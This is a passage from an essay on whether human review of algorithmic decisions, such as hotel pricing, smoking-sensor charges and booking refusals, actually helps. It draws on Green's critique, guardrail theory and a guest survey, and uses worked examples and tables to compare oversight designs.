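4. The condition therefore gives little protection.
5. It nevertheless reassures the public and moves the blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

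Nearly everything depends on the third step, and Green provides a good deal of evidence about it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, but this typically makes decisions worse because the judges detain too many people. As for the usual remedies, explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

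Green illustrates the fifth step with the case of a Detroit man whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A hotel clerk is in a similar position to those officers when she has to defend a sensor she did not choose. The hotel keeps the fee if the charge is upheld, but can blame her for not checking if it turns out to be false.

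Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that software should decide alone. He writes about governments, which people cannot choose to avoid, but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. A 50-room hotel can ask its pricing software vendor for evidence that employees catch the system's errors, even though a public vote on the software would be unrealistic.

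### The best reply

The most promising reply accepts the evidence but limits its scope. In many of the studies, people had to judge a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with little information that the algorithm lacked. An employee who checks a room after a smoking alert has a different task. She can see a hot flat iron and smell hair spray without knowing how the sensor works.

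Green himself mentions a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes similar research on a hotline for reports of child maltreatment. A technical fault had fed the system incorrect data, and staff were more likely to override its risk scores when the scores were wrong. They presumably noticed because they also knew what the caller had told them. Hotel managers' overrides also helped with group bookings, where a manager may have spoken to the organiser, but hurt with individual travellers.

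A human reviewer is more likely to help where the software is often wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors but wrongly reverses 4 percent of the good decisions. The reviewer then corrects 30 errors and introduces 38, raising the total from 50 to 58.

- Errors corrected: 0.60 × 50 = 30
- New errors: 0.04 × 950 = 38

The reviewer makes the results worse, although she catches most of the mistakes. But if she reviews only 100 decisions that include 40 of the errors, she corrects 24 and adds 2.4 new ones. A hotel should therefore have its employees focus on cases where errors are common, as they may be with smoking alerts, and where a person can learn something new.

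The reply does little to refute Green's fifth step, which is that oversight would let managers and vendors off too lightly even if it worked. Rulings like *Moffatt* help by making the company pay, but they do not stop it from disciplining the clerk. The reply also depends on data that few hotels collect, such as how often their employees' overrides turn out to be right, and a hotel without such data has no good answer to Green.

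### Five ways to involve a person

| Design | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | A few serious decisions, such as dismissals | People stop looking when there are many |
| Approval outside a range | Many decisions of measurable size, such as prices | Harmful outputs inside the range go through |
| Sampling and audit | Errors that follow a pattern | Help comes too late for most of those affected |
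| Appeal to someone who can reverse the decision | Charges and other decisions that money can undo | Only people who know about it and persist will benefit |
| Ban on automation | Decisions where any unexamined error is unacceptable | People can be slow, biased or wrong too |

Human approval of every output becomes a formality when there are too many to review, although it sounds like the most reassuring safeguard. A manager with 7,300 prices to approve would need about 20 hours to give each one ten seconds, so in practice she would approve them in bulk. Where there are fewer decisions, people could make a preliminary judgement before they see the software's suggestion, an improvement that Green considers promising. For example, a supervisor could decide how many rooms an injured attendant can clean before opening the app's plan.

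Requiring approval only for price changes outside a set range lets managers focus on unusual cases. In Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots*, the consultant Terence Ronson suggests that a named manager should review any price change above a threshold such as £20 or 5 percent. He also advises hotels to let new software recommend prices but not set them until it has a good record.

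Ronson's own example shows that a threshold is not enough. At an unnamed 280-room hotel, software recommended cutting weekend rates by £35 because it had missed a conference added to the calendar two days earlier. The revenue manager accepted the cut without checking the data, and the hotel lost money. The cut exceeded his £20 threshold, so Ronson's rule would have sent it to the same manager who approved it. She also needed recent events displayed on the screen and a reason to check them.

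An audit can find errors that nobody reports. If 1 percent of a hotel group's charges are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one wrong charge, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. However, the auditor must be able to determine whether a charge was right, which for smoking charges requires that someone inspected the room at the time.

Appeals require few resources because most decisions are never appealed, but Green objects that they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Hotels could reduce this burden by collecting a disputed charge only after the appeal and by having someone other than the person who approved the charge review the case.

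A ban on automated decisions makes sense in a few cases, such as dismissing an employee or evicting a guest at night. Requiring a human decision does not guarantee a fair result, though, since Airbnb hosts have rejected guests with distinctively Black names. In some cases, it is better to have a rule that applies to both people and software, like the one on reserved accessible rooms.

### When a price limit helps and when it hurts

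Approval thresholds and price caps are guardrails, and Chen, Hu and Li offer a theory of when they improve results. They start with a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and won't go above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the two:

final price = min(a, h)

where a is the algorithm's price and h is the human limit.

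The first result is that the manager's limit usually adds nothing once there is enough data, provided the software's decisions keep improving with more data and the limit does not. But the limit can still help when the software does not properly account for competitors, uses the wrong model of demand, or has errors in its data.

Suppose a hotel caps its rate at 200 euros, and mispricing costs it 10 cents times the square of the error in euros. On an ordinary Tuesday the best price is 170 euros, but the software recommends 260 because someone has entered a group booking twice. On the night of a trade fair, the best price is 280 euros and the software correctly detects strong demand.

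| Night | Best price | Software's price | Price with cap | Loss without cap | Loss with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday with a data error | 170 | 260 | 200 | 810 | 90 |
| Trade fair | 280 | 270 | 200 | 10 | 640 |
| Normal night | 180 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 10 |

The cap saves 720 euros on the Tuesday and costs 630 on the night of the fair. If the hotel has four such data errors and ten trade-fair nights a year, the cap leaves it 3,420 euros worse off. With this kind of loss, a cap that changes the price improves the result only if the best price is below the midpoint between the cap and the software's price:

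best price < (a + h) / 2

The midpoint is 230 euros on the Tuesday and 235 on the night of the fair, so the cap helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

The manager can keep most of the benefit by raising the cap to 300 euros for the ten nights when she knows there are fairs. The hotel then saves 2,880 euros a year from the four data errors and loses nothing on the fairs. A limit that someone updates reflects much more human knowledge than one set in March and left unchanged.

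Field evidence also suggests that human knowledge is most useful where data are scarce. Chen, Hu and Li cite an experiment in which merchants changed a central planning system's recommendations. The changes reduced profits overall but increased them for growing products with little sales history. A newly opened wing might be the nearest equivalent for a hotel.

The theory measures success by the decision-maker's own loss, so it cannot show which limits are right. An emergency cap may cost a hotel money every time it takes effect and still serve its purpose of protecting the guest.

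### What guests think of AI decisions

Guests' views also bear on how much hotels should automate. In *Letting AI make decisions for me*, Morosan and Dursun-Cengizci (2023) surveyed 400 American hotel guests about "technology agency", or how far they would let AI systems make decisions for them during a stay. The strongest predictor of acceptance was whether guests considered the systems ethical, followed by the benefits they expected. Guests who saw greater risks were less willing to accept AI decisions. Their sense of risk came partly from the systems' unpredictability and partly from a fear of losing their own competence.

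The survey recorded attitudes at one time, so it cannot show that making a system more ethical would make guests accept it. People who already like AI may also be more inclined to call it ethical. And a guest may welcome AI that decides on her behalf, for instance by choosing her room temperature, but still want a person to handle decisions that go against her, such as adding a smoking charge.

Hotel Dive, a trade publication, reports that the researchers advise hotels to explain what AI decides and which data it needs. It adds that hotels can reassure guests that staff can reverse any AI decision. That reassurance is honest only if the clerk on duty has the log-in, the time and the permission to reverse one. Otherwise it creates the false sense of security that Green warns about.

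### A test for any decision

A hotel can choose among these designs by asking five questions about each type of decision.

| Question | Ordinary room price | Smoking charge | Refused last-minute booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it in time? | Yes, before most guests book | Yes, with a refund | Often not, if the stay is tonight |
| What can the person lose? | A few euros | Several hundred euros | A preferred house, or a safe place to sleep |
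| What facts might the software lack? | A newly announced conference | Hair spray or a humidifier | Why she needs the house |
| How many decisions are there? | Thousands a day | A few a night in a large hotel | Up to 20,000 over a holiday weekend |
| Who gains from an error? | Sometimes the hotel, sometimes the guest | The hotel, and perhaps the supplier | The host, who avoids a small risk |
| Suitable design | Software sets prices within a range that a manager updates | An employee inspects before the hotel charges | Fast review by an agent who can approve the booking |

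The first two questions determine when a person has to be available. If the harm is serious and nobody can undo it in time, someone must be able to step in before the decision takes effect or within minutes. The third question determines whether a person would improve the decision. If the reviewer has only the software's score, her approval adds little, and the hotel would do better to test the software or give her a way to find out more.

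Volume limits how many cases people can consider, but it is a weaker reason to forgo human review than it seems. If one in ten of the 20,000 guests whom Airbnb turned away over a July 4 weekend had asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the work would have taken about 333 hours, which 14 agents could finish in three eight-hour days.

The last question determines who should check. The first manager at the Kimpton Palladian in Seattle relied on the company that had sold the sensor to tell him whether a smoking alert was right. A hotel that profits from false charges should give disputes to someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the fees, and should let that person refund the guest without asking the manager who charged her.
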